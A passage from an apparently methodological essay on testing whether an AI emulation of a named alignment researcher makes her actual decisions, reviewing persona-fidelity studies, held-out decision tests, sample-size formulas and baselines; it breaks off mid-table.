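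Here, optimising for likeness came with more agreement on content, which counts against any general rule that raising a likeness score reduces fidelity. It may matter that the reward compared each reply with the person's real reply to the same message, whereas an ordinary persona score compares it with a description or an entire corpus. A reward like this contains some information about what the person said. The judge's instructions covered the person's motive and the immediate context as well as style.

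Agreement with users' actual messages was also so low that it had little room to fall. In a comparison of different ways to describe the user, one simulator trained with the Turing reward had a similarity of only 4.7% on chat and 3.3% on Reddit. The model rarely guessed the right next message because so many others were plausible.

In the same comparison, replies generated from a short persona summary, without the person's earlier messages, seemed about as human but matched the content of the real replies less well. Training the rival on content barely improved the judge's rating of human likeness. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on either content matching or human likeness without doing well on the other.

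Neither measure shows whether a reply agrees with the researcher's decision. A reply like answer A could make the wrong recommendation and still cover most of the researcher's points and get a good similarity score, because the wrong recommendation would count as only one missed point.

### Customers who should have walked away

Checking decisions requires a record of what real people decided. Liang Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, the source of the distinction between communicative and decision fidelity, uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most were parents looking for a match for an adult child, and 793 of the customers paid.

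Chen replayed real conversations up to points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's turns. At each point, the simulator gets the conversation so far and the customer's profile, and writes the customer's next message. If it had simulated a whole conversation, the dialogue would soon have diverged from the real one, leaving no real message to compare with the simulator's.

A second model labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated label minus the real one, averaged over each conversation. Both messages follow the same history and get their labels from the same model, so a general tendency to label too high affects both equally.

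| Simulator | Bias for customers who didn't buy | Bias for customers who bought | Gap | Gap as d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, playing the customer | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek, playing the customer | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the typical spread between conversations. The d of 0.38 is fairly small, but it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

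The simulated customers behaved much like the real ones who went on to buy, but showed much more interest than the real ones who didn't. For example, when one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the messages and considered buying in 21.9%, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5% and considered buying in 40.1%.

Telling the simulator that it may be uninterested, impatient or silent cut the average bias about five-fold, from +0.24 to −0.04, so the new version would have passed a check of average behaviour. But the instruction made everyone it simulated more reluctant, including people who in reality were about to pay. The gap between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, from d = 0.38 to d = 0.34.

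An operator could easily make the same mistake with an anchor by telling an emulation to be more sceptical until its approval rate matches the researcher's, without checking which experiments it approves.

Chen treats a gap of zero as perfect fidelity, which seems too strict because the simulator doesn't know who will end up paying. People's next messages depend partly on things they haven't mentioned, such as a spouse's objections, so even an ideal prediction from the conversation so far would somewhat overrate the interest of people who later leave and underrate that of people who later pay. The instructed simulator's errors follow this same pattern. Some of the remaining gap is probably unavoidable, but the study can't separate that part from the rest. The missing information doesn't explain the original simulator's strong lean towards buying, however.

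The study covers one service in one language, and a model assigned all the labels. Labels from another model family showed a similar gap (d = 0.42) on a smaller sample. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) also compares how simulated and real users respond after a model disagrees with them, starting from the same real conversation histories. That response matters for an emulated researcher too, since a colleague will often want to know whether she would give way.

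### Characters who know who they are

Operators often check a persona by asking the model about it. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' *ANIMASK* (2026), six models got high average scores on such checks, but the persona had only a limited effect on what they did.

The researchers took 40 short stories and drama scripts, stopped each one partway through, and let the models play the characters from there. At five points they interviewed each character about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100 for all six models, and they typically didn't decline. By this measure, most personas lasted for the whole story, though 17–34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the researchers' test for a persona that stays present.

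Zhang and colleagues then reran each choice that had consequences with the persona removed, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge classified how hard the character pushed in both versions, on a scale of yield, hold, press, oppose and cross (crossing a line, for instance by threats or deception). The judge also decided, without seeing what the character did, which of these the persona called for.

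Characters who had passed the interviews made 2,824 such choices. In about three quarters of them, the model without the persona already did something the persona would accept. In the rest, the persona determined the action 54–68% of the time for five models and 36% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

With the persona in place, Gemini's actions fitted it 83% of the time, which looks like good role-play. But 81% fitted without it.

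One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits each time. Then, at a moment when her persona called for force, she backed down, just as the model did without a persona. Across 546 combinations of character and model, the traits score had almost no relation to how often the persona changed a character's choices, with rank correlations between −0.22 and +0.09 depending on the model. This evidence is limited because the researchers had excluded characters who did badly in the interviews. The remaining scores were mostly very high, which left little variation for anything to correlate with.

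The models were usually more cautious than their characters. When a persona called for crossing a line, the model did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% or less when the persona called for yielding, holding or pressing. Most of the stories stalled as a result. Only seven of the 240 simulated versions ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 human authors had resolved the central conflict.

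An emulation of a researcher known for abandoning whole projects after one bad result might likewise describe her ruthlessness correctly, then suggest running a few more checks. But we should be careful about applying the numbers to researchers, because the characters are fictional and the "right" action is a judge's reading of a character sheet. The scale also records only how forcefully someone acts. Funding the check and funding the larger run could both count as "press", in which case *ANIMASK* would treat answers A and B as the same choice.

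### What the model reports and what others notice

Two studies compared a persona's answers about itself with the behaviour other people would see. In the first, *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Leins, whose comparison of anchors used a similar persona, is a co-author.

Each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner who only asked simple follow-up questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire as its character. Three of the seven models also rated the symptoms visible in each conversation, without seeing the persona instructions. The questionnaire scores and observer ratings both run from 0 to 36.

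The second study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), used five models and nine turns, and added a scripted version in which fixed questions kept bringing the student back to lectures, group work and homework. The model answered each questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so that answering couldn't reinforce the persona in the original.

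| Personas with strong symptoms | Change in self-report | Change in observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation about work, turns 6 to 18 | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| Open conversation about school, turns 3 to 9 | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Scripted conversation about school, turns 3 to 9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In open conversation, the characters kept reporting the same symptoms, but observers saw fewer of them. The size of the drop varied by model. In the first study, the observer rating fell by 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1.

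The persona may have worn off, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may also have moved to subjects where symptoms don't come up. An observer can't rate a student's trouble with homework if nobody mentions homework. The scripted result fits this second explanation well, since the fixed questions kept giving symptoms a chance to appear. It also fits the first, because the questions could have served as reminders of the persona. Either way, the self-reports did not show a change that a teacher practising with the simulated student would have noticed.

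Self-reports could also differ greatly from behaviour before any drift. In the second study, some models received only the instruction "You are a student". Their average self-reported symptom score was 18.2, about the same as that of the personas with moderate ADHD, but observers gave them 4.4 and the moderate personas 16.6.

If an operator asks an emulated researcher, three hours into a session, whether she still tries to disprove results before scaling them up, the emulation will probably say yes. The description of this habit is still in the prompt, and the question refers directly to it. The operator would learn more by showing the emulation a new proposal and asking what to fund.

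Neither study shows whether the characters were realistic. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had psychologists check the observer ratings on 20 texts, and the ratings agreed closely, but no one compared the characters with people who have ADHD.

### How close this comes to a named researcher

Anchoring a named researcher involves adjusting something to raise a persona score for one real person, in the hope that the simulation will make the decisions that person would. Each study has some of these features.

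| Study | Raised a persona score on purpose | Compared with real people | Looked at choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, only at the content of replies |
| *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* | No, but changed an instruction | Yes | Yes, by how close customers were to buying |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by how forceful they were |
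| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, both studies | No | No | No, only at visible symptoms |

No published experiment appears to have tuned an anchor for a named researcher by a persona score and tracked whether the emulation's decisions became more or less like the researcher's. Studies that simulate a single individual are uncommon even without such tuning. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) observes that most simulation studies try to reproduce how people behave in general. It cites an exception by Petrov and colleagues (2024), who gave GPT-4 extensive biographical information about one person and found that it failed to reproduce that person's answers to psychological questionnaires. GPT-4 is now very old, and the study tested questionnaire answers rather than research decisions, so its result may not apply here.

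The sales study is probably the best guide to what an operator should worry about, because it uses real choices and a plausible fix that improved the average without identifying the right people. But its customers were strangers with short profiles, and a researcher with a large corpus gives a model much more material. That could make her decisions easier to predict, but it also gives the model many more phrases to copy.

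The training results don't show which way the simulated researcher's decisions would move. Xu and colleagues found lower fidelity in two models and higher fidelity in a third, and Wang and colleagues found that content improved when the reward included the person's real replies. An operator who tunes an anchor by its persona score could get any of these outcomes while the score rises.

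## Building a test from the person's own decisions

Decision agreement is the share of test questions on which the emulation chooses what the person chose. It is trivial to calculate. Most of the work is in preparing the questions, which takes five steps.

### 1. Collect dated decisions

A decision is usable if the person had at least two real options, took one, and left a dated record of it. For the researcher with the lie detector, good sources are her reviews of papers and grant applications, her votes on funding panels, her lab notes on what to run next, and the emails in which she ended projects. Her public essays are a poorer source because they mostly defend things she did. An experiment she dropped may appear only in private notes, so the operator needs her permission and probably her help.

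For each decision, the operator writes down the date, the options, what the researcher knew at the time and what she chose. The operator can easily include later knowledge by mistake. If the description mentions that the detector "later proved unreliable", someone who doesn't know the researcher could still guess that she funded the check. A colleague who doesn't know what she chose can look through the descriptions for hints like this.

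When the researcher has changed her position, a test question must give the date of the decision and the evidence she had then. Suppose she opposed releasing her detector's code until 2024 and supported it afterwards. Either answer can be correct, depending on the date. These decisions are worth including because an emulation that repeats her best-known opinion will get some of them wrong.

### 2. Keep the answers away from the model

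A held-out decision is a real choice that the operator keeps out of everything used to build or tune the emulation. Removing the document that records the decision isn't enough, because people discuss their decisions later. If she funded the check in March and explained why in a June essay, the essay contains the answer. The safest rule is to set a cutoff date, take all test decisions from after it, and keep everything she wrote after it out of the prompt, the retrieval store and the training data.

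*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) held out text in a similar way from the public-domain autobiographies of 14 people, including Saint Augustine and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Gulaya split each book in half, used one half to produce a description of how the writer reasons, and drew questions from the other. A model predicted how the writer would respond to each situation, and a panel of judge models scored from 1 to 5 how well the prediction matched the writer's own words. Autobiographies are not ideal for this because their writers already know how later events turned out when they write the early chapters, a problem that dated notes and reviews avoid.

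The answers may also have been in the model's pretraining data, the large body of text used in its initial training. Decisions made after that data ends avoid this problem. For older decisions, the operator can test how well the model predicts them without any information about the person. When Gulaya ran the model this way, its answers averaged 2.0 or less for nine of the 14 authors, where 1 means a refusal or an irrelevant answer and 2 means a wrong prediction. The score for Benjamin Franklin, an extra subject included because he is so well known, was above 3. A model may therefore have learned little about how a published author thinks, although its score may understate what it learned if it refused to answer.

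An operator can ask the model each question twice without the corpus, once with the researcher's name and once without. If the model picks her choice well above chance only when given her name, it already has information about her, perhaps including the decision itself. If it does equally well both times, the question is probably too easy.

Checks for memorised text can also raise false alarms. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that the study listed a December 2025 paper as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025. Dates are therefore better evidence than a memorisation check when the two conflict.

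### 3. Turn each decision into a choice

The question describes the situation and offers, say, four options. One is what the researcher chose, and the others are what other competent people did in the same situation. If the operator invented three foolish alternatives instead, any good assistant would pass without knowing anything about the researcher.

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best test to follow for this step. It uses 11 characters, two for each of five personality traits (one very high, one very low) and one neutral. A language model wrote 1,000 memories for each character, covering ages 6 to 50. All the characters then faced the same 64 situations, such as a schoolmate asking them to lie to a teacher about a lost model of the solar system.

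For each character and situation, models from three companies drafted responses. Three researchers compared the drafts, with instructions to judge the decision rather than the writing style, and a senior professor settled disagreements. The wrong options in each question were other characters' approved responses to the same situation. A model selected these, leaving out any that were too close to the right answer or obviously irrelevant. This produced 673 questions. Four other experts checked 176 of them. Three experts answered each of these questions independently, and at least two of the three always picked the intended response.

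The models under test got the character's occupation, the situation and the four options, but not the personality profile. Without memories, all 16 models scored between 24.5% and 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This near-chance score is the most important property to copy, because it means the right option doesn't stand out as the sensible one. With relevant memories, the best system, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 64.9%. On a subset of 150 questions, four psychology students with the same memories averaged 80.8%, compared with 64.0% for Gemini. The students may have had an advantage because they could compare options across questions, and the right answer to one question was often a wrong option in another.

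Peng and colleagues also varied which memories the models received.

| Memories supplied | Average accuracy of 16 models |
|---|---|
| The character's own, chosen for this situation | 42.6% |
| The character's own, chosen for another situation at the same stage of life | 37.1% |
| The character's own, chosen at random | 36.7% |
| Another character's, chosen for this situation | 23.5% |

When the models had another character's memories, their accuracy fell slightly below chance, presumably because those memories sometimes pointed to that character's own response, which could be among the wrong options. The models were therefore using information about the particular character, and whose memories they had mattered more than whether the memories fitted the situation.

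The characters are synthetic, so these percentages are limited evidence about a real researcher. The "correct" choices are experts' opinions about what an invented person would do, and the memories come from a model instructed to express the same personality. When Gemini received the hidden profile as well as the memories, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. A real researcher's behaviour doesn't come from a profile and is probably less consistent, so her choices may be harder to predict than a character's.

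One printed question also shows what to avoid. In all four options, the character files the same complaint about an injustice in the community. The correct option is the most concise, and its solitary, well-prepared approach suits an introverted game developer. That may be a good way to test a game character, but in a test for the researcher it would again reward manner. Her options should differ in what gets done, as in this example with invented colleagues.

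| Option | Who chose it |
|---|---|
| Run the detector on the larger model | Colleague 1 |
| Test whether the detector responds to lying or to hesitant wording | The researcher |
| Collect more examples of lies before any further test | Colleague 2 |
| Give the money to a different project | Colleague 3 |

The emulation sees only the left column, in random order. Someone should write all the options in the same plain style and at similar length, and leave out the reasons, since a phrase like "suppose I'm wrong about this" would identify hers. The in-character classifier can then be used to check the wording. If it can pick her option out of four much more than 25% of the time, some of her voice is still there.

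Multiple choice makes the task easier in one respect, because the emulation doesn't have to think of the check itself. To test whether it can, the operator can first ask for an open-ended recommendation and have a judge match it to one of the four options or to none.

The last row of the HEART-Bench table suggests a control that every test of this kind should include: giving the emulation someone else's corpus. Gulaya did this with real people. A description of the right author raised scores by 0.35 points over no information, and a description of a different author, assigned at random, raised them by 0.15, more than two-fifths as much. With deliberately mismatched authors, scores fell by 0.25.

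These figures partly reflect how willing the model was to answer. Without information, it hedged in 41.2% of responses, and a confident wrong answer about the right person scores higher than a refusal. With the mismatched descriptions, it hedged or pointed out the mismatch 60.6% of the time, so some of the drop came from the model noticing the swap. A test that requires the emulation to pick an option avoids both problems. Gulaya, whose address is at Base Layer, also has a commercial interest in the results. Base Layer's software produced the descriptions and is one of the memory systems compared.

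The most informative substitute for the researcher's corpus is a close colleague's corpus, from someone with similar interests. If the emulation's decisions match hers just as often with that corpus, it has learned to decide like a typical sceptical alignment researcher, and the anchor isn't preserving anything specific to her.

### 4. Ask for fresh decisions

The record will probably be too short, and it covers only problems she has already faced. The operator can add new problems by writing up experiments that nobody has run and asking her which she would fund. Her answers can't be in any model's training data.

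The person being emulated has to answer before she sees what the emulation chose. Otherwise, a fluent argument in her own voice might persuade her, or she might approve an answer that she finds reasonable but would never have given. Her choice should go into a dated file, along with how confident she is and whether she would rather not choose.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes an Anthropic test with 92 pairs of safety proposals and is a useful guide to collecting such choices. Ten safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, a researcher's strong-confidence preferences matched those of researchers from outside the discussion 68% of the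 time. The final test kept only strong-confidence preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

Although each label in the test is one researcher's preference, Baig and colleagues designed the process to find cases where people agree. That makes sense for measuring good research judgement in general, but it is wrong for emulating one person because it removes many of the cases where she would differ from her colleagues.

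The recorded discussions help separate useful disagreement from noise. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from valuing importance, tractability and novelty differently. An emulation should reproduce the researcher's expectations and values, but it need not reproduce her misreadings. The operator could ask her to summarise each proposal in a sentence before she chooses, so that someone can correct a misreading without arguing about the merits.

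She also needs enough time. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. If people will use the emulation for decisions she would normally think about for a week, ten-minute answers are a poor standard for testing it.

Baig and colleagues found two problems in the models' answers that could also affect an emulation. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the test should present the options for each question in more than one order. Models that had seen examples of researchers' preferences also often relied on crude rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. An emulation could do well on many of the lie-detector researcher's decisions by always choosing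 the check. The test therefore needs some decisions where she departed from her usual choice, such as when she scaled up immediately because the check would have taken more resources than the run.

A test can also measure research judgement by results, without relying on anyone's opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing a model's experiments need to reach a given score on eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert attempts. But a high score on this test is not evidence that a model would choose the same experiments as a particular researcher, and an accurate emulation of a mediocre researcher should do badly on it.

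### 5. Ask early and late in long sessions

Agreement at the start of a session is weak evidence that an anchor works, so the operator needs to ask the same questions early and late. If the late questions were harder, the emulation would seem to drift even if its judgement hadn't changed.

The session in between should consist of research tasks, because in experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, personas wore off faster during tasks than during interviews. Each anchor should get the same sequence of tasks. The operator could also replay the openings of the researcher's real conversations, as Chen did with the matchmaking customers.

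At each measuring point, the operator copies the session, asks the copy one test question, and then deletes the copy. If the questions were asked in the main session, earlier answers would stay in the context, and the emulation could appear stable just by repeating them. The questions might also act as anchors by reminding the emulation of its persona.

Suppose two anchors both agree with the researcher on 66% of decisions at the start, but after three hours one has fallen to 50% and the other to 60%. A test with only fresh sessions would find no difference between them.

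None of this takes more of the researcher's time, because she answers each question only once. The emulation has to answer 1,840 times, to cover every combination of 230 decisions, two anchors, two measuring points and two orders of the options.

### How many decisions the test needs

Both anchors should be tested on the same decisions, so that the comparison depends only on questions where exactly one of them matches the researcher.

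Let d be the share of questions where exactly one anchor matches her, and δ the true difference in their decision agreement. Score each question +1 if only the second anchor matches, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is δ, and its variance per question is d − δ², or simply d if the anchors are equally good. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of decisions is approximately

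N = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

With d = 0.30 and δ = 0.10, this comes to about 230 decisions. The better anchor would be the only match on about 46 of them, and the other would be the only match on about 23. The remaining 161 wouldn't help separate the two anchors.

| Share of questions where exactly one anchor matches | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
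| 20% | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 30% | 940 | 233 | 56 |
| 40% | 1,253 | 312 | 76 |

If the operator used different questions for each anchor, detecting a difference between 60% and 70% agreement would take about 355 decisions per anchor, or 710 in all.

Few researchers have 230 well-documented decisions, so much of the total will have to be new ones. In the TASTE study, researchers spent 90 minutes reading and scoring 15 proposals, or six minutes each. At that pace, 230 choices between two proposals would take 46 hours, which is a lot to ask of someone people want to emulate because her time is scarce.

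Smaller tests can still detect serious damage. In the invented steering example, agreement fell from 69% at the best strength to 53% at the strength with the highest voice score. If one of these settings matched her decision and the other didn't on 30% of questions, about 90 decisions would be enough to detect that 16-point drop. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels in TASTE, so in principle those labels could test an emulation of that person, but they would reliably detect only a difference of about 24 points or more.

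The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but real decisions often aren't. If the researcher scored forty grant applications, the operator could form hundreds of pairs in which she clearly preferred one. But an emulation that misunderstands a single application might get every pair containing it wrong. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs for this reason. Peng and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole situations, because each situation had several questions.

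As a rough guide, decisions in groups of size m with a correlation of r within each group require 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions as independent decisions. Groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 would raise the number of questions needed from 230 to more than 410. The operator would do better to collect only a few decisions from each occasion and cover more occasions.

### Problems she has never worked on

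The operator can use existing records to partly test the emulation on unfamiliar problems by holding out a whole topic. For example, the operator could remove everything the researcher wrote about lie detection, build the emulation from the rest, and test it on her decisions about lie detectors. If its decisions still match hers, the emulation is applying her judgement from other subjects to this one.

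The memory experiments in HEART-Bench are somewhat encouraging. Accuracy fell only from 42.6% to 37.1%, still well above chance, when the models had a character's memories from other situations. But their creators gave those characters the same few traits in every situation, whereas a researcher may be sceptical about lie detectors and surprisingly trusting about mathematical proofs.

With fresh elicitation, the researcher can also answer questions about work that didn't exist when she wrote her corpus. The operator could include problems ranging from close to her own work, such as a new kind of lie detector, to far from it, such as a proposal about AI governance, and report agreement separately for each distance. If agreement is good near her field but no better than the unpersonalised model's further away, users will know when to stop trusting the emulation.

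All of this requires her cooperation. If she has died or won't take part, the operator can test only against the decisions she left behind. People who knew her could guess what she would have said, but even when the experts on Daniel Dennett only had to recognise his real answers, they picked them out about half the time.

Even an available researcher may have no settled view. She might want to run a small pilot or talk to colleagues first, and her choice would depend on what she learned. If she is pressed to answer in ten minutes, she will, and an emulation may predict that answer correctly without predicting what she would have decided after a month. Asking her the same question again later will show how stable her answer is. If it changes for no apparent reason, the emulation had no fixed decision to match.

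The test can't cover some questions. Nobody can check today what she would think of an experiment in ten years' time. She also can't meaningfully judge a proposal she doesn't understand, and there may be many of those as AI systems produce more of the research. The emulation will still answer such questions in her voice, but the operator will have no decision of hers to compare the answers with.

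## Reading the results: ceilings, baselines and misleading averages

If the emulation matches the researcher on 66% of her decisions, that score could be close to the best possible or barely better than the score of a model with no information about her. To tell which, the operator needs to know how often she would make the same decisions if asked again, and how often that model would match her.

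### How often the person agrees with herself

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Self-agreement is how often a person repeats her earlier answer. Many studies treat it as a ceiling and divide the simulation's accuracy by it. If the researcher repeats 80% of her choices, a simulation that matches 66% of them has a normalised accuracy of 66/80, or about 83%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a normalised accuracy of 100% means the simulation matches the person as well as she matches herself two weeks later.

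The best-known figure of this kind comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. A language model then used each transcript to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The original version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is not the raw share of answers the simulations got right.

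In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins (simulations of particular real people) of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. The twins scored 71.7% on questions kept out of the prompt. The people themselves scored 81.7% when they answered again at least about two weeks later. Dividing the twins' score by the people's gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

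Dividing by self-agreement assumes, to begin with, that guessing earns nothing. In *Twin-2K-500* it earned a lot, because a near miss got partial credit. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 83% on that question. Random answers scored 59.2% overall, which comes to a normalised accuracy of 72%. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between a baseline and the person the simulation closes:

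share of gap closed = (A − B) / (S − B)

A is the simulation's accuracy, B is the baseline's and S is self-agreement. The Park rows below use the study's latest version, in which Claude Opus 5.5 received both the interview and the person's other survey answers.

| Simulation | Self-agreement | Baseline | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twin-2K-500*, 71.7% | 81.7% | Random answers, 59.2% | 56% |
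| Park and colleagues, 72.8% | 79.5% | Random answers, 35.2% | 85% |
| Park and colleagues, 72.8% | 79.5% | Everyone's most common answer, 59.3% | 67% |
| Park and colleagues, 72.8% | 79.5% | Model given only demographics, 60.4% | 65% |

The same simulation closes 85% or 65% of the gap, depending on the baseline, so a result is hard to interpret without its baseline.

Self-agreement is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit, so dividing by it can also give a score above 100%. Suppose the researcher would fund the check nine times out of ten if asked afresh each time. Two of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An emulation that always funds the check will match her 90% of the time, and dividing 90% by 82% gives a normalised accuracy of about 110%.

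Finally, the method treats changes in her answers as noise, which is fairly safe for survey attitudes over two weeks. Park and colleagues found that their participants' consistency was higher than the estimated reliability of the same questions for 108 of 131 questions, and they suspect that some people remembered their first answers. A researcher may well remember an unusual proposal, which would raise her self-agreement and make the emulation look worse. She may also have read a new paper in between and changed her mind, which the emulation could not be expected to predict without the paper.

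Averaging can distort the ratio too. On personality traits, Park and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.86 between the simulation's trait scores and the person's, compared with 0.95 between the person's own two sets of scores. Yet the normalised figure is 1.00, probably because they divide person by person before averaging, so a few people with very inconsistent answers produce huge ratios. The latest version of the study does better by reporting raw accuracy and self-agreement side by side in its main text.

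### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), mostly at Columbia University, ran a much harder test by inviting the people in *Twin-2K-500* back for new studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports 19 preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers published their plans and the outcomes they would measure beforehand. The 164 outcomes included whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

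They also ran the same model, GPT-4.1, with less information about each person.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona, with answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | .746 | .145 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |
| No model, random answers | .629 | .001 |

The full persona's accuracy of .748 is less impressive next to the baselines. Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers about their personality, reasoning and preferences raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over giving it only age, education, politics and a few similar facts, and that difference was not statistically significant. The full persona beat no persona by 1.4 points, a statistically significant but tiny gain.

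The correlations show a clearer benefit. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with those of the people they simulated, to see whether high-scoring twins belonged to high-scoring people. The full persona raised the average correlation from .145 to .197. That is still weak, and the mega-study compares it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

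Accuracy depends heavily on how much people agree. Suppose 95 out of 100 researchers say they would publish a correction after finding a serious bug in their code. A model that predicts "publish" for everyone is right 95% of the time, even with no information about the individual researchers.

A second model reads their work and correctly identifies four of the five who wouldn't publish, but it also wrongly picks out six others.

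| Model | Right answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "publish" for everyone | 95 | 95% | Undefined, usually counted as 0 |
| Picks out ten people, four of them correctly | 93 | 93% | 0.54 |

By accuracy, reading their work made the model worse. By correlation, the second model is the only one that can tell these researchers apart.

Correlation can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect errors that shift everyone's predictions equally. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The demographic twins both answer 3, and the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. On the real outcome behind this example, the full persona raised correlation from .105 to .555, but accuracy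 only from .892 to .907.

An operator with only one researcher can't compute a correlation across people. The operator can instead correlate the researcher's answers with the emulation's across questions, but this mostly rewards knowing which questions get high answers from everyone. Park and colleagues found that the choice between these two correlations can reverse a comparison. Their participants played five games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to a stranger.

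| Economic games | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across one person's five choices | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Correlation across people within each game | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The demographic simulation did better when measured across each person's choices, while the richer simulation did better when measured across people. Neither could predict much about who would be generous.

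Zhang and Ma (2026) found the same split in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, which examines whether answers measure the traits they are supposed to measure. They built twins from the *Twin-2K-500* answers with several other models. Accuracy on the original held-out tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across each person's answers were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below .30 and were no better than chance for about half of the tasks.

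Zhang and Ma also tried adjusting personality answers afterwards so that their overall distribution matched the human one. This consistently lowered the correlations across people. Like the instruction that made every simulated matchmaking customer more reluctant, the adjustment improved the match to the group as a whole but not to individual people.

### Five distortions

The mega-study describes five ways in which its twins differed from people.

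- *Insufficient individuation.* Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model with no persona than to those of the people they represented.
- *Stereotyping.* The twins were closer still to the versions built from demographics alone.
- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
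- *Ideological biases.* They trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of technology, including hiring by algorithm.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins knew facts that their humans didn't, and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement.

For an emulated researcher, insufficient individuation and stereotyping matter most. An insufficiently individuated emulation gives the default assistant's recommendations under the researcher's name. A stereotyped one gives those of a typical sceptical alignment researcher, which is harder to notice because the real researcher would often recommend the same things.

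Hyper-rationality matters whenever her actual choice depends on ignorance or a bias that a model tends not to reproduce. She may not have read the paper that settles a question, or she may keep a failing project going because she has spent three years on it. In *Twin-2K-500*, people imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. In Zhang and Ma's tests, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models whose rates they give. The distortion varies between models. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human patterns they looked for, while the others reproduced between five and seven.

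A bias towards technology could especially affect the emulation of an alignment researcher, since much of her work is deciding how far to trust AI systems. The mega-study didn't include questions like that, so this effect is unconfirmed, but the possibility is a reason to include some in her test. Representation bias is a difference between groups, so a test of one person can't detect it. It still suggests that a method validated on one researcher may work less well for a colleague with more unusual views.

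### Two baselines and the questions where she differs

The mega-study's most useful lesson for an operator is to compare every result with a baseline. An operator needs both a no-persona baseline, which is the same model with no corpus, and a wrong-person baseline, which is the same model with a close colleague's corpus.

Even with both baselines, an overall average can hide the result that matters. In this invented test of 100 decisions, the researcher chose what most of her colleagues would have chosen on 70 and chose differently on the other 30.

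| | Matches on 70 shared choices | Matches on 30 departures | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 63 | 3 | 66 |
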